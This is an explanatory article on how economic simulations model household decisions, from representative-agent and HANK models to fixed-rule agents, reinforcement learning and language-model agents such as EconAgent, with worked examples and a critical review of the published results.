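# Language-model agents as decision-makers in economic simulations

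## How do economic models usually represent people's decisions?

An economic simulation is a computer model in which simulated people, firms and officials make choices, and the program works out the resulting prices, wages, taxes and savings. Central banks, finance ministries and university economists use such models to study questions that are hard to test in a real country, such as what happens to employment if the government sends every household a cheque. The results depend heavily on how the model turns a household's circumstances into a decision. Since 2023, researchers have built simulations in which a large language model, the kind of text-trained program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes that decision. Economists already had several other ways to model these decisions.

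The differences show up when a household receives an unexpected $1,000 and has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Economists call the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a given period its marginal propensity to consume, or MPC. The MPC affects how much a stimulus payment raises output and how changes in interest rates spread through the economy. For payments of $500 to $1,000, most estimates put the average MPC for non-durable goods and services between 15 and 25 percent per quarter, according to Kaplan and Violante (2022) in *The Marginal Propensity to Consume in Heterogeneous Agent Models*. Real households would therefore spend an average of roughly $150 to $250 of the money on these goods and services within three months.

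### One household that stands for everyone

For decades the benchmark in the study of booms and recessions was the representative-agent model, in which one household, choosing as well as it possibly can, stands for all the households in the country. Its decision is a maximisation problem. Spending cₜ in year t gives the household satisfaction, or utility, u(cₜ), and each further dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. The household is also somewhat impatient, so it multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor β slightly below one. It chooses a whole plan of spending that makes

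E₀[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

as large as possible, subject to a budget that must hold every year:

cₜ + bₜ₊₁ = (1 + r)bₜ + yₜ

Here yₜ is income, bₜ is the savings brought into the year, r is the interest rate, and E₀ is the household's expectation given what it knows at the start. The household carries forward whatever it does not spend, with interest. Perla's *Permanent Income Model* traces this account of spending to Milton Friedman's work in the 1950s and its modern form to Robert Hall's in the late 1970s.

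If a plan is the best available, no small rearrangement can improve it. Suppose the household spends one dollar less this year and saves it. It gives up u′(cₜ), the utility of its last dollar of spending this year. Next year it has 1 + r more dollars to spend, each worth u′(cₜ₊₁), and it discounts the result by β. At the best plan the loss equals the expected gain:

u′(cₜ) = β(1 + r)Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

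Under the Euler equation, a household puts off some of its spending when the interest rate rises, because saving earns more. *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2018) shows that in simple representative-agent models, this equation accounts for the entire response of spending to interest rates.

The MPC takes a few more lines. Assume that the household plans over an infinite horizon, faces no uncertainty and no limit on borrowing, and that β(1 + r) = 1, so that its impatience exactly cancels the reward for waiting. The Euler equation then shrinks to u′(cₜ) = u′(cₜ₊₁), which means that spending is the same every year. Call that amount c. The value today of everything the household will ever spend must equal its lifetime resources W, that is, its savings plus today's value of all its income:

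c + c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … = c(1 + r)/r = W

and therefore

c = [r/(1 + r)]W

A one-time payment of $1,000 raises W by $1,000, so yearly spending rises by r/(1 + r) times $1,000. At 4 percent interest, the household spends $38.46 and saves the other $961.54, which grows back to $1,000 in a year, so the household can do this every year forever. A permanent raise of $1,000 a year is worth $1,000 × (1 + r)/r today, or $26,000. Yearly spending rises by r/(1 + r) of that, which is $1,000, so the household spends the whole raise. Its MPC is therefore about 0.04 for a one-time payment and 1 for a permanent raise.

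The prediction about lasting changes in income has held up fairly well, but the one about windfalls has held up badly. Carlsson, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data*, used Swedish tax registers for 2000 to 2007 and found that a permanent 1 percent change in income moved spending by about 1 percent. People spent about half of temporary income within the year. The share ranged from 0.7 in the tenth of the sample with the least cash relative to normal income to 0.3 in the tenth with the most. Some of this money went on durable goods such as cars, which raises the figures, but even the tenth with the most cash spent far more than the predicted 4 cents per dollar.

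To plan its spending, the household has to forecast its income, interest rates and taxes, and the symbol Eₜ in the Euler equation represents those forecasts. Economists usually make the strong assumption that the household has rational expectations, meaning that it uses all the information it has and its forecasts agree with the probabilities the model generates. Its forecasts can be wrong in any one year, but they cannot keep missing in the same direction. Its spending therefore changes only when it learns something new. *Stochastic Permanent Income Model and Government Fiscal Policy* shows that spending changes by 1 − β times the present value of the revisions to the household's income forecasts, and this fraction equals r/(1 + r) when β(1 + r) = 1. A pay rise the household has long expected does not change its spending when the rise arrives, because the household adjusted when it first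 heard the news.

Rational expectations also gave economists a reason to distrust any formula fitted to past behaviour. People's past behaviour reflects what they expected under past policy, so when policy changes, their expectations change, and the fitted formula may stop working. This objection is called the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas.

Suppose that for twenty years the government has sent the household above only one-off payments. An economist studies the records, finds that the household spends 4 cents of each extra dollar, and adopts that as a rule. Then the government cuts taxes permanently. The rule predicts that the household will still spend 4 cents of each extra dollar, but it spends the whole dollar. Its tastes are the same, but an extra dollar today now implies extra dollars in future. The lecture notes *Rational Expectations, Consumption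 and Asset Pricing* use this same theory of spending to illustrate how econometrics can mislead about a change of policy. Many economists concluded from Lucas that they should model tastes and constraints, which policy presumably doesn't change, and work out behaviour afresh for each policy. This is the best argument for using such an unrealistic model of a household.

### Many households that optimise

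Other critics accepted the assumption that people maximise utility but objected to representing a whole population as one maximiser. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that even if every person in a country maximises utility, their combined choices need not resemble those of any single maximiser. He drew on theorems that Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel proved in the 1970s. When the demands of individuals with well-behaved preferences are added up, total demand has no sudden jumps, total spending matches total budgets, and only relative prices matter, but total demand can otherwise take almost any shape. A population can pick x when y is on offer and later pick y when x is on offer, which a textbook individual never does.

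Kirman's objections are strongest when the representative agent is used to judge policy. A stand-in household that matches the country before a reform may not match it afterwards, since many reforms are meant to affect people differently. Stricter margin requirements, which limit how far investors can buy shares with borrowed money, change the behaviour of only some investors, so an economist who studied their effect on the old stand-in would get it wrong. Even a stand-in that matches the country both before and after is an unreliable guide to which situation is better. In Kirman's two-person example, the stand-in prefers situation a to situation b, while both of the actual people prefer b. The representative agent also makes theories harder to test, because when data reject a model, economists cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour is wrong or only the assumption that one household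 is enough. Kirman concluded that economists should abandon the representative agent.

Later work has mostly weakened the case for the representative agent. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, prove that a representative agent who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only if, among other conditions, utility is linear in what people receive. Linear utility rules out the declining value of an extra dollar, on which the smoothing of spending depends. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built an economy of varied households and found that a single household could reproduce its totals only if that household's utility were unstable or broke the rule of declining value.

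Economists kept using a single representative household for some time. Kaplan and Violante (2018), in *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks*, give two reasons. Models with many different households were very hard to compute, and Per Krusell and Anthony Smith had found in 1998 that in many such models average wealth is enough to forecast prices, because the rich own most of the wealth and behave much like the representative household. Many economists concluded that including differences between households made models harder to compute but changed the results little. The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis undermined that view. Falling house prices hit some households far harder than others, and how much each one cut its spending depended on its debts and available cash.

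Economists responded with heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian models, or HANK. "New Keynesian" means that firms find it costly to change their prices, so the central bank's interest rate can affect output and jobs. The models include a great many households, each solving the same sort of problem as the representative household. But each household has its own ups and downs in income, which it cannot fully insure against, and a limit on how much it can borrow. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, households hold both liquid savings, such as bank deposits, which earn little, and illiquid savings, such as housing and retirement accounts, which earn more but are costly to withdraw.

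In this model, how a household responds to a $1,000 windfall depends on its liquid savings. A household with plenty of them behaves much like the representative household. One with none is at its borrowing limit and would like to spend more now and less later, but cannot. The Euler equation therefore no longer holds as an equality, and the household spends a large part of any windfall. About a third of American households live hand to mouth in this sense, and around two thirds of those own substantial illiquid wealth. With these households in the model, Kaplan and Violante report an average MPC of 15 to 20 percent per quarter, or $150 to $200 of the $1,000. An otherwise similar representative-agent model gives 0.5 percent, or $5.

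Differences among households are not enough on their own to produce a high marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of a windfall that households spend. In their 2022 article, Kaplan and Violante solve a model with only one kind of savings, matched to average American wealth, and find a quarterly MPC of 4.6 percent. Households with almost no wealth spend nearly 29 percent of a windfall, but they make up only about 2 percent of households in the model, compared with 14 percent in the data, because households that plan well save enough to avoid that position.

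How much the change matters depends on the question. If all households become more patient and cut back, the two types of model produce almost the same path of total spending. If the central bank raises interest rates, Kaplan and Violante find that spending falls about 50 percent more in the first quarter in the representative-agent model. If the government borrows to make payments to households, spending in the representative-agent model does not change. The household foresees the taxes that will repay the debt, so it knows its lifetime resources are the same and saves every dollar. (The $38 above applies only to a windfall that is not taxed back later.) In HANK models, households at their borrowing limit spend much of the payment.

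Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models keep rational expectations, which is a demanding assumption because each household has to know both its own financial position and how the whole distribution of wealth will evolve. Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, asks why anyone should expect people to solve problems that computers can't.

### Agents that follow fixed rules

Farmer's alternative is the agent-based model, a simulation of many agents whose interactions produce the totals. The modeller gives each agent a way to make decisions, writes the markets and institutions into software, and runs the program. The modeller does not assume that supply will equal demand. In most such models, agents decide using a behavioural rule, a fixed equation that turns an agent's circumstances into a choice.

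Lengnick (2013), in *Agent-based macroeconomics*, built a deliberately small example with 1,000 households and 100 firms. At the start of each month a household plans its purchases by the rule

c = min{(m/P)^0.9, m/P}

where m is the money it holds and P is the average price at the seven firms it buys from. The ratio m/P is therefore the quantity of goods it could afford if it spent everything. Raising that quantity to the power 0.9 makes purchases grow with wealth, but more slowly than wealth does. The "min" covers a household too poor to buy even one unit, for which the power formula would call for more than it can pay. The household spreads the month's purchases evenly over 21 working days, visiting one of its firms at random each day and trying others if the shelves are short.

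Differentiating the rule gives an MPC of 0.9 × (m/P)^−0.1 for any household that can afford more than one unit. A household with money for 100 units buys 63 of them and would spend about 57 cents of an extra dollar within the month. With money for 1,000 units, it buys about 500 and would spend 45 cents. Richer households spend a smaller share of a windfall, as in the Swedish data, but both shares are far above the 15 to 25 percent a quarter that Kaplan and Violante cite. Lengnick wanted to reproduce regularities of the business cycle and did not try to match this figure.

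The formula does not include the interest rate, age, job security or any forecast. Two households with the same money and facing the same prices therefore buy the same amount, even if one expects to lose its job next week.

Lengnick adapted the spending rule from an earlier agent-based model, and cites evidence on household spending and the theory of saving under uncertainty to support the claim that spending rises with wealth at a declining rate. After setting the parameters, Lengnick ran the simulation for 1,000 months to remove the effect of the starting conditions and for 6,000 more to collect results, then compared the economy-wide totals with stylised facts, the broad regularities of economic data. The simulated economy had booms and slumps without any outside shock, unemployment between 0 and 4.3 percent, and the usual tendency for low unemployment to go with high inflation. These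 results are good evidence that simple rules can generate realistic cycles, but weak evidence for the rule's exponent of 0.9, since many other rules might pass the same check. Lengnick names the modeller's enormous freedom of choice as the main weakness of the method.

Farmer describes ways to base decision rules more firmly on evidence. Modellers can ask psychologists who have run experiments, or take the rules from records of similar decisions. Farmer's team did the latter for a model of the Washington DC housing market, using census data on what people with a given income and wealth choose. One reason to use such household-level data is that national statistics contain little data. The quarterly statistics since the Second World War come to some 300 observations, and one of Farmer's students compressed the standard series into about 500 bytes. Conventional central-bank models have 40 or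 50 free parameters to estimate from those statistics.

Some decision rules need less precision than others. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger agent-based model, in which firms forecast demand with one of five simple rules and switch towards whichever has recently forecast best. They varied twelve parameters one at a time, using an average of between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs for each outcome they measured. Changes to credit, policy and the structure of the economy affected the results most, while several of the changes to the forecasting rules had much weaker effects. This gives modellers some reason to worry less about exact coefficients, but the finding covers only firms' forecasts in one model, and household spending was not tested.

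Farmer grants that fixed rules are still open to the Lucas critique but thinks economists overstate the danger. Some rules, such as "imitate whoever is doing best", adapt by themselves when policy changes, and regulators impose others. Lengnick's spending rule neither adapts nor is imposed by regulators. A household that follows it responds to a one-off refund exactly as it responds to the first instalment of a permanent tax cut.

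### Agents that learn by trial and error

Modellers can also let agents find their own rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. A simulated household trained this way starts with a neural network that chooses almost at random. Each period, the network takes in prices and the household's savings and wage, and outputs a choice. The simulation computes the result, and the household receives a reward, typically the utility of what it consumes minus the effort of its work. The training program then adjusts the network to make choices followed by higher total reward more likely, and repeats the process over many simulated lives.

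A prominent example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Its simulated workers earn income by gathering materials, trading them and building houses. A simulated government learns which income-tax rates to set, and the workers learn to adapt to them.

The household still aims to maximize the discounted sum of utility from the representative-agent model, but it learns by trial and error instead of solving equations. Under the same assumptions as before, perfect training would lead it to spend $38 of its $1,000. In practice, training may fall well short of perfect, because a household that learns only from its own experience can need millions of periods to find even a simple spending rule that is close to the best one.

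The method is attractive as a response to the Lucas critique. Farmer proposes training the agents under the old policy, training them again under the new one, and comparing what they do. But there are many learning algorithms, and nobody yet knows which of them learns as people do. Representing varied households is also difficult, because a separate network for each one greatly increases the amount of training. In *EconAgent*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason for turning to language models.

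### Which step a language model takes over

An LLM agent is a simulated person, firm or official whose choices come from a large language model given a text description of the agent's situation. For the household with the $1,000, the program would write a short passage containing a persona (a profile such as a 42-year-old nurse with two children), the household's wage and savings, recent prices, and the unexpected payment. It would then prompt the model for the share of the money the household spends this month and multiply the number the model returns by what the household has.

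The environment is the part of the simulation that turns the agents' choices into prices, wages, taxes and stocks of goods. In most simulations with language-model agents, it still consists of fixed equations, much like those in an agent-based model. The language model replaces only the step from an agent's circumstances to its choice. At that step in other models, the representative household solves a maximisation problem, Lengnick's household applies a formula, and the AI Economist's workers use a trained network.

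A modeller who takes this step no longer specifies a utility function, discount factor or exponent. The household's answer depends instead on the wording of the description and on regularities that the language model learned from its training text. Farmer sees promise in this, because machine learning of this sort can aim to imitate how people really decide rather than to find the best decision. The description can also include facts that Lengnick's formula has no place for, such as that a tax cut is permanent or that the nurse's hospital is about to close. But the modeller can't derive the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) in advance. The answer could be $38, $200 or $570, and the modeller has to run the model to find out, then compare the result with what households do.

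## How does a simulated economy run when a language model decides?

Many later simulations build on EconAgent, an early design that simulates 100 American households over 20 years. *Large Language Model-Empowered Agents for Simulating Macroeconomic Activities* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) described the first version, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the finished paper in 2024. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, makes each household's choices. Researchers still use EconAgent's prompts and equations, now with much stronger models.

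Each step of the simulation covers one month. For each of the 100 households, the program sends the language model a short description of the household's situation. The model returns one number for how willing the household is to work and another for how much of its money it wants to spend. Fixed equations turn these 200 numbers into output, taxes, prices, wages and interest. The results go into the next month's descriptions.

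### The prompt and the two answers

Each household has a persona with a name, an age, a home city and a job. Li and colleagues drew the wages from a Pareto distribution, in which a few people earn far more than everyone else, and gave each household a job that matched its wage. Dog walkers and house cleaners are in the lowest band, below $2,454 a month, while psychiatrists and anaesthesiologists are in a band from $35,469 to $52,370.

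The paper includes one full prompt, which describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York City in February 2001. Mills can expect to earn $84,144.58 this month, and last month spent $49,825.69, paid $28,216.98 in tax and got $6,351.29 back from the government. Mills has $12,456.42 in savings, the bank pays 3 percent interest, and essential goods cost $135.82 on average. The prompt also lists the tax brackets and attributes the latest falls in wages and prices to deflation.

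It ends with a request for two numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.02. One is Mills's willingness to work this month. The other is the share of all savings and income that Mills will spend on essential goods.

The program treats the willingness to work as a probability, so an answer of 0.94 gives the household a 94 percent chance of working. A household that works earns a full month's wage for 168 hours, and one that doesn't work earns nothing.

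The monthly figures go back only one month, so Li and colleagues added a memory. The program keeps earlier exchanges with the model, and once a quarter it prompts the model to reflect on how the economy has been moving. These reflections inform later decisions. A full run of 24,000 monthly decisions and 8,000 quarterly reflections takes about two hours and costs about $30, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

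### From the answers to prices and wages

The language model has no part in the rest of the month. The program first collects income tax, at rates that rise from 10 percent on the first $808 of monthly income to 37 percent on anything above $42,525. It then divides the revenue equally among all the households.

The figures in the Mills prompt are enough to work out the model's January answer for spending. With those brackets, a tax bill of $28,216.98 implies a wage of $84,147.81. Subtracting the tax and adding the $6,351.29 from the government leaves $62,282.12. Mills spent $49,825.69, or 80 percent of that total, and the remainder matches the savings in the prompt to within a cent. The model's answer must therefore have been 0.80.

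Next comes production. There is only one kind of good, and every household that works adds the same amount to the stock G:

G ← G + 168 × A × (number of households working)

Here A is a productivity factor, which is 1 in the example below. The athlete on $84,000 a month and the dog walker on $2,000 each produce 168 units. Demand D is the total amount that households want to spend, divided by the price P. The program then measures the gap between demand and stock:

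φ = (D − G) / max(D, G)

When φ is positive, there is a shortage: the price rises by a random percentage between zero and 10 percent of φ, and each household's wage rises by a random percentage between zero and 5 percent of φ. When φ is negative, there is a surplus, and both fall in the same way. The reasoning is that firms short of goods would pay more to attract workers and then raise prices to protect their profits.

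Suppose all 100 households work and no stock is left from earlier months. Supply is 100 × 168 = 16,800 units. If the households want 20,000 units, then φ = 3,200/20,000 = 0.16. The price rises by up to 1.6 percent and wages by up to 0.8 percent. If the same shortage happened every month, the price would rise by an average of 0.8 percent a month, or about 10 percent a year.

Households shop in random order until the goods run out. If each wants 200 units, the first 84 households get everything they want, and the last 16 get nothing and keep their money. Unsold goods stay in stock for the next month.

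Once a year the bank pays interest on savings and sets a new rate with a version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula for how central banks respond to the economy:

r = max(rⁿ + π* + a(π − π*) + b(uⁿ − u), 0)

The interest rate r rises when inflation π is above its target π*, and falls when unemployment u is above its normal level uⁿ. The numbers a and b set how strongly the bank reacts, and rⁿ is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. For example, suppose rⁿ is 1 percent, the inflation target is 2 percent, normal unemployment is 4 percent, and a and b are both one half. The bank pays 3 percent when inflation is on target and unemployment is normal. If inflation rises to 5 percent and unemployment stays at 4 percent, the bank pays 4.5 percent.

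### Twenty simulated years

After the third year, inflation stayed mostly between -5 and 5 percent, and unemployment moved between 2 and 12 percent. Unemployment rose after year 15, so Li and colleagues ran the simulation for five more years and saw unemployment fall again. Five repeat runs gave similar results, as did a run with 300 households.

EconAgent also tests for two stylised facts. The Phillips curve is the tendency for wages or prices to rise faster when unemployment is low. Okun's law is the tendency for output to grow more slowly, or shrink, when unemployment rises. Both correlations should be negative, with −1 being a perfect inverse relationship. EconAgent's correlations were −0.619 for the Phillips curve, measured with wages, and −0.918 for Okun's law. In the economies where households followed fixed rules, the Phillips curve correlation was positive.

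Li and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them in 10-year runs. Without the module that supplies the persona and the economic details, inflation and unemployment hardly moved. Without the quarterly reflection, inflation approached 15 percent in the first three years. The model's answers depend on the information it gets.

Separate regressions on each household's 240 monthly decisions support the same conclusion. Savings had a statistically significant effect on spending for all 100 households, the expected wage for 65 and the interest rate for 49. The same three variables had a significant effect on the decision to work for 56, 60 and 31 households, respectively. Chance alone would produce about 5 in each case. But the counts don't show the direction of the effect, so a household that worked more when its wage rose and one that worked less would both be counted.

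The best-known experiment with EconAgent simulates the COVID-19 pandemic. The only change Li and colleagues made was to add a sentence to every prompt from March 2020 in the simulated calendar, saying that the federal government had declared a national emergency because of the outbreak. Unemployment jumped and stayed well above its level in a run without the sentence. The numbers did not match the real ones, and Li and colleagues claim only a qualitative likeness. Still, a modeller using fixed rules would have had to decide in advance how a pandemic changes each equation.

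### Unemployment without employers

EconAgent has no firms, and nobody in it loses a job or fails to find one. Each household works with a probability set by its own stated willingness to work, and it is "unemployed" when the random draw keeps it from working. Apart from random variation, the unemployment rate is one minus the average willingness to work, so a rate of 6 percent means that the average was about 0.94. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and want one, so most of EconAgent's unemployed would count as outside the labour force.

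In EconAgent, no employer pays the wages and no shop receives the spending. In an ordinary recession, sales fall, firms cut jobs, and laid-off workers spend less. In the simulation, a fall in sales can reduce employment only if the next month's prompt leads the model to choose less work. Li and colleagues list firms that set prices and hire workers among the features still missing.

This changes how to read the COVID-19 result. The added sentence made households less willing to work, and in one quarterly reflection the model gave health concerns and job security as reasons. Health concerns did keep some people at home in 2020, but most of the rise in real unemployment came from employers who closed or laid off staff. Worry about job security is also an odd reason to turn down work. Li and colleagues attribute the lasting rise in simulated unemployment to the absence of government support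 in the simulation. A simpler explanation is that the sentence about the emergency stayed in every later prompt. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on accounts of how the pandemic affected jobs, a problem known as leakage.

The result for Okun's law is weaker still, because the equations guarantee it. Output is 168 units times the number of households working, so when unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent, the number at work per 100 households falls from 96 to 94 and output falls by 2/96, or 2.1 percent. In real economies, hours, productivity and the size of the workforce also change, so the relationship can only be established from data. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) rebuilt EconAgent's market and replaced the language model with a fair coin. With each household working half the time at random, the correlation for Okun's law was −0.998.

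### Why wages rise when unemployment is low

The Phillips curve depends on what households do, because none of the equations links unemployment to wages directly. Wages respond to the gap between demand and supply, and unemployment reduces both. When fewer people work, they produce less, which tends to cause a shortage and raise wages. Households also earn less and so spend less, which tends to cause a surplus and lower wages. If output falls by a larger fraction than spending does, wages rise with unemployment and the Phillips curve slopes up instead of down.

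Suppose demand and supply are both 16,800 units, and then 10 of the 100 households stop working. Output falls by 10 percent to 15,120 units, and nothing makes up for the loss. Suppose also that every household had the same amount of money, half of it savings and half this month's pay. If each household still spends the same share of its money, the 10 without pay can live on savings for a while, spending half as much as before. Total demand therefore falls by only 5 percent, to 15,960 units, and the resulting shortage raises wages by up to 0.26 percent.

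Wages fall only if households in general become more cautious. If all 100 also cut the share they spend by a tenth, demand drops to 14,364 units. This creates a surplus of 5 percent, and wages fall by up to 0.25 percent.

Li and colleagues attribute this kind of caution to GPT-3.5. Households spent a significantly smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. But the prompt in the paper doesn't include the unemployment rate, so households must have been reacting to something else that changed at the same time, probably wages or prices.

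The correlation can also arise because prices affect work. The same shortage raises both prices and wages. If households become more willing to work when prices are rising, unemployment will be low in the months when wages rise, even if nobody spends more cautiously. Itkin tested how strong a Phillips curve each kind of response could produce. The correlation could reach −0.80 when willingness to work rose with prices, but only about −0.43 when households responded through consumption. When willingness to work depended on employment, the correlation had the wrong sign, at +0.40. On this evidence, cautious spending alone can't account for the published −0.619.

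The wording of the prompt makes such a response more likely. According to the February prompt, Mills's expected income has fallen because of "the deflation of the labor market". The wage fell from $84,147.81 in January to $84,144.58 in February, a cut of $3.23, or less than a hundredth of one percent. Few people would notice it. But books and news reports about deflation usually describe recessions, and a language model has learned from many of them, so the word alone may be enough to produce a gloomy answer.

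One of the model's explanations fits this account. Li and colleagues picked a household at random, gave the model that household's exchanges from the year with the highest unemployment, and asked for the reasons behind its spending. The model mentioned continued deflation in the labour market and wrote that the household had slightly lowered both its spending and its willingness to work. The model wrote this afterwards, so it may not describe what produced the original answers. Working less also may not make sense here. Prices in EconAgent move about twice as much as wages, so a month's pay tends to buy a little more during deflation.

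The strength of the Phillips curve also depends on how the prompt is worded and whether the model reasons before answering. Itkin collected thousands of answers to EconAgent's household prompts from DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for about a dollar, then fitted a 12-parameter formula to them and used it to make decisions for 100 households. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning first, the Phillips-curve correlation was −0.43 with plain wording, but more dramatic wording about inflation eliminated the curve, giving a correlation of +0.04. When DeepSeek reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation was −0.73 with the plain wording and −0.66 with the dramatic wording. Related models that also reasoned first gave −0.78 and −0.84.

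With a short prompt, the correlation also strengthened as the population grew, from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, because individual random outcomes average out in a larger group. These experiments show that a figure such as −0.619 applies to one combination of model, prompt and population size. They don't show exactly what GPT-3.5 did in the original run, because they used a formula fitted to DeepSeek's answers.

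Other researchers have repeated the simulation with newer models, and their results conflict. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 households for 240 months with several models, without separate modules for memory or personas. Both stylised facts appeared with every model, which suggests that they come mostly from the monthly prompt and the equations and do not require the more elaborate parts of EconAgent. However, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, produced consistently higher unemployment than the others, and the larger GPT-4.1 produced much faster growth.

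Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, built a successor to EconAgent that uses GPT-4o-mini and nearly the same price and wage equations. They found a Phillips correlation of −0.522 for their own system, but report that EconAgent failed at least one of the two tests. Their EconAgent result contradicts both the original paper and Kuroki and colleagues. Chance may partly explain the disagreement. When Itkin repeated the same simulation 24 times with different random draws, the standard deviation of the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the prompt.

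Liu and colleagues also hand-coded some of the households' caution. Their system keeps a running score of each household's economic mood, and when confidence is low, an equation uses a gloomy score to reduce spending and increase willingness to work. A Phillips curve from this economy therefore results only partly from the language model's decisions.

### Rules taken out of their own models

The case for the language model rests partly on how badly the alternatives did. Li and colleagues compared EconAgent with rules from two established agent-based models, Lengnick's and CATS, and with a version of the AI Economist, which learns by trial and error. They made some effort to be fair by trying several parameter values and choosing those that gave the most reasonable economy. But the Lengnick and CATS rules were written for economies with firms, and EconAgent has none.

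Lengnick's spending rule survived the move, and with the parameter that Li and colleagues chose it even kept its exponent of 0.9. The part of the model that determines employment could not survive, because there it is firms that hire and fire. Li and colleagues replaced it with a formula of their own:

willingness to work = [wage / (savings × (1 + r))]^0.1

Under this formula, households work less as they get richer. At 3 percent interest, a household with savings worth two months' wages has a willingness to work of 0.93, and one with savings worth ten months' wages has 0.79. If every household had ten months' wages in savings, unemployment would be 21 percent. Lengnick's model has no equivalent formula.

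Neither formula responds to hard times in general, so households that keep their pay have little reason to spend more carefully when others stop working. As in the example with 10 idle households, spending can then fall by less than output, which gives a Phillips curve with the wrong slope. Lengnick's full model, which includes firms, gets the slope right. The University of Essex's *A Simple Agent-based Macroeconomic Model*, a version that master's students built as an exercise, does too. The failure therefore comes from moving the formulas into a different simulation, but *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the verdict in a table where both Lengnick's model and CATS fail the test.

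A modeller can also give rule-based households the caution that Li and colleagues attribute to the language model. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent Based models* (2013) includes a version in which households save more when unemployment rises. Even without an outside shock, that economy sometimes had sudden spikes in unemployment, followed by recovery. Comparing EconAgent with rules like these would be a much harder test than the one it passed.

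The version of the AI Economist did worst. Li and colleagues left it out of the Phillips comparison because its unemployment was so high, and when Liu and colleagues ran their own version, unemployment settled near 46 percent. Li and colleagues had rewritten the agents' reward to suit the new environment, multiplying the satisfaction from savings by the satisfaction from consumption and then subtracting a cost for working. The high unemployment may only mean that this reward, or the training, was a poor fit. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-3.5 did better than these substitutes in this environment, but it doesn't establish that language models beat rules in general.

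### Adding the missing firms

Later simulations include employers again. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), language models still make households' decisions, while a single firm sets production, prices and wages by fixed rules.

Feng and colleagues made the firms LLM agents too. They criticised EconAgent for reducing economic life to two numbers, work and consumption. In their simulated city, firms set prices, output and wages, post vacancies and lay people off. Households can accept a job, refuse it or resign, and they also choose housing, investments and a mix of goods. Firms are more productive when their workers have the right skills. A household can want a job and not have one, which is impossible in EconAgent. The simulation also reproduces the Beveridge curve, the tendency for vacancies to be scarce when unemployment is high. EconAgent cannot do this because it has no vacancies.

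## What does the modeller still have to choose?

Modellers who replace the spending equation with a language model still make many decisions themselves, such as whether to include employers. Li and colleagues left employers out of EconAgent, while Feng and colleagues included them in SimCity. Readers can easily miss such decisions among the prompts, answer formats and program settings.

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a blueprint for simulated economies that makes many of these decisions explicit. The modeller specifies each agent's role, objective and constraints, the information it receives, the actions it can take and how many past periods it remembers. For the environment, the modeller specifies the accounts, the order in which actions take effect and the rule that sets prices. The modeller also has to find personas and pick a language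 model. Lengnick's spending rule puts its main assumption in a single exponent, 0.9, which anyone can look up and dispute, whereas in a simulation with LLM agents, comparable assumptions are spread over all of these settings.

### Whom the agent stands for

An LLM agent can stand for a person, an optimiser or an AI system acting as itself. EconAgent's households stand for people. *MALLES* (Wu, Liu and Deng, 2026) describes another framework, the LLM Economist, in which simulated workers optimise how much they work and a planner proposes taxes meant to maximise social welfare.

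Some prompts mix the first two. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* simulates 20 households to study how economic experience shapes people's opinions. One persona is a 29-year-old woman who is introverted and agreeable. The prompt also includes the sentence "You will be happy if you consume more", which is a utility function in words, and a statement that work has no downside except the time it takes. Another sentence advises people who are struggling financially to work hard. Among poor households that chose either "high" or "low" work, removing this advice lowered the share choosing "high" only slightly, from 84 to 82 percent.

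The choice also determines what counts as a realistic result. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 LLM agents who work shifts and buy food, some of whom own businesses. In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, they still held 96.7 percent of the money. Two estimates of the share they spent were 3.3 and 4.0 percent, and neither differs reliably from zero.

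Regmi and colleagues call this a sharp outlier because they put the human figure at 20 to 50 percent. But the comparison depends on the length of time. The estimates that Kaplan and Violante cite, 15 to 25 percent, cover a quarter. Spread evenly, they come to between 2 and 4 percent in 13 days. Real households probably spend fastest just after the money arrives, so the agents may still spend too little, but the gap is much smaller than it looks. The representative household, which spends 4 percent in a year, would spend only about 0.14 percent in 13 days. The agents therefore spend somewhat less than real people and far more than an optimising household. Neither benchmark applies if the agents stand for AI systems that might one day run real businesses.

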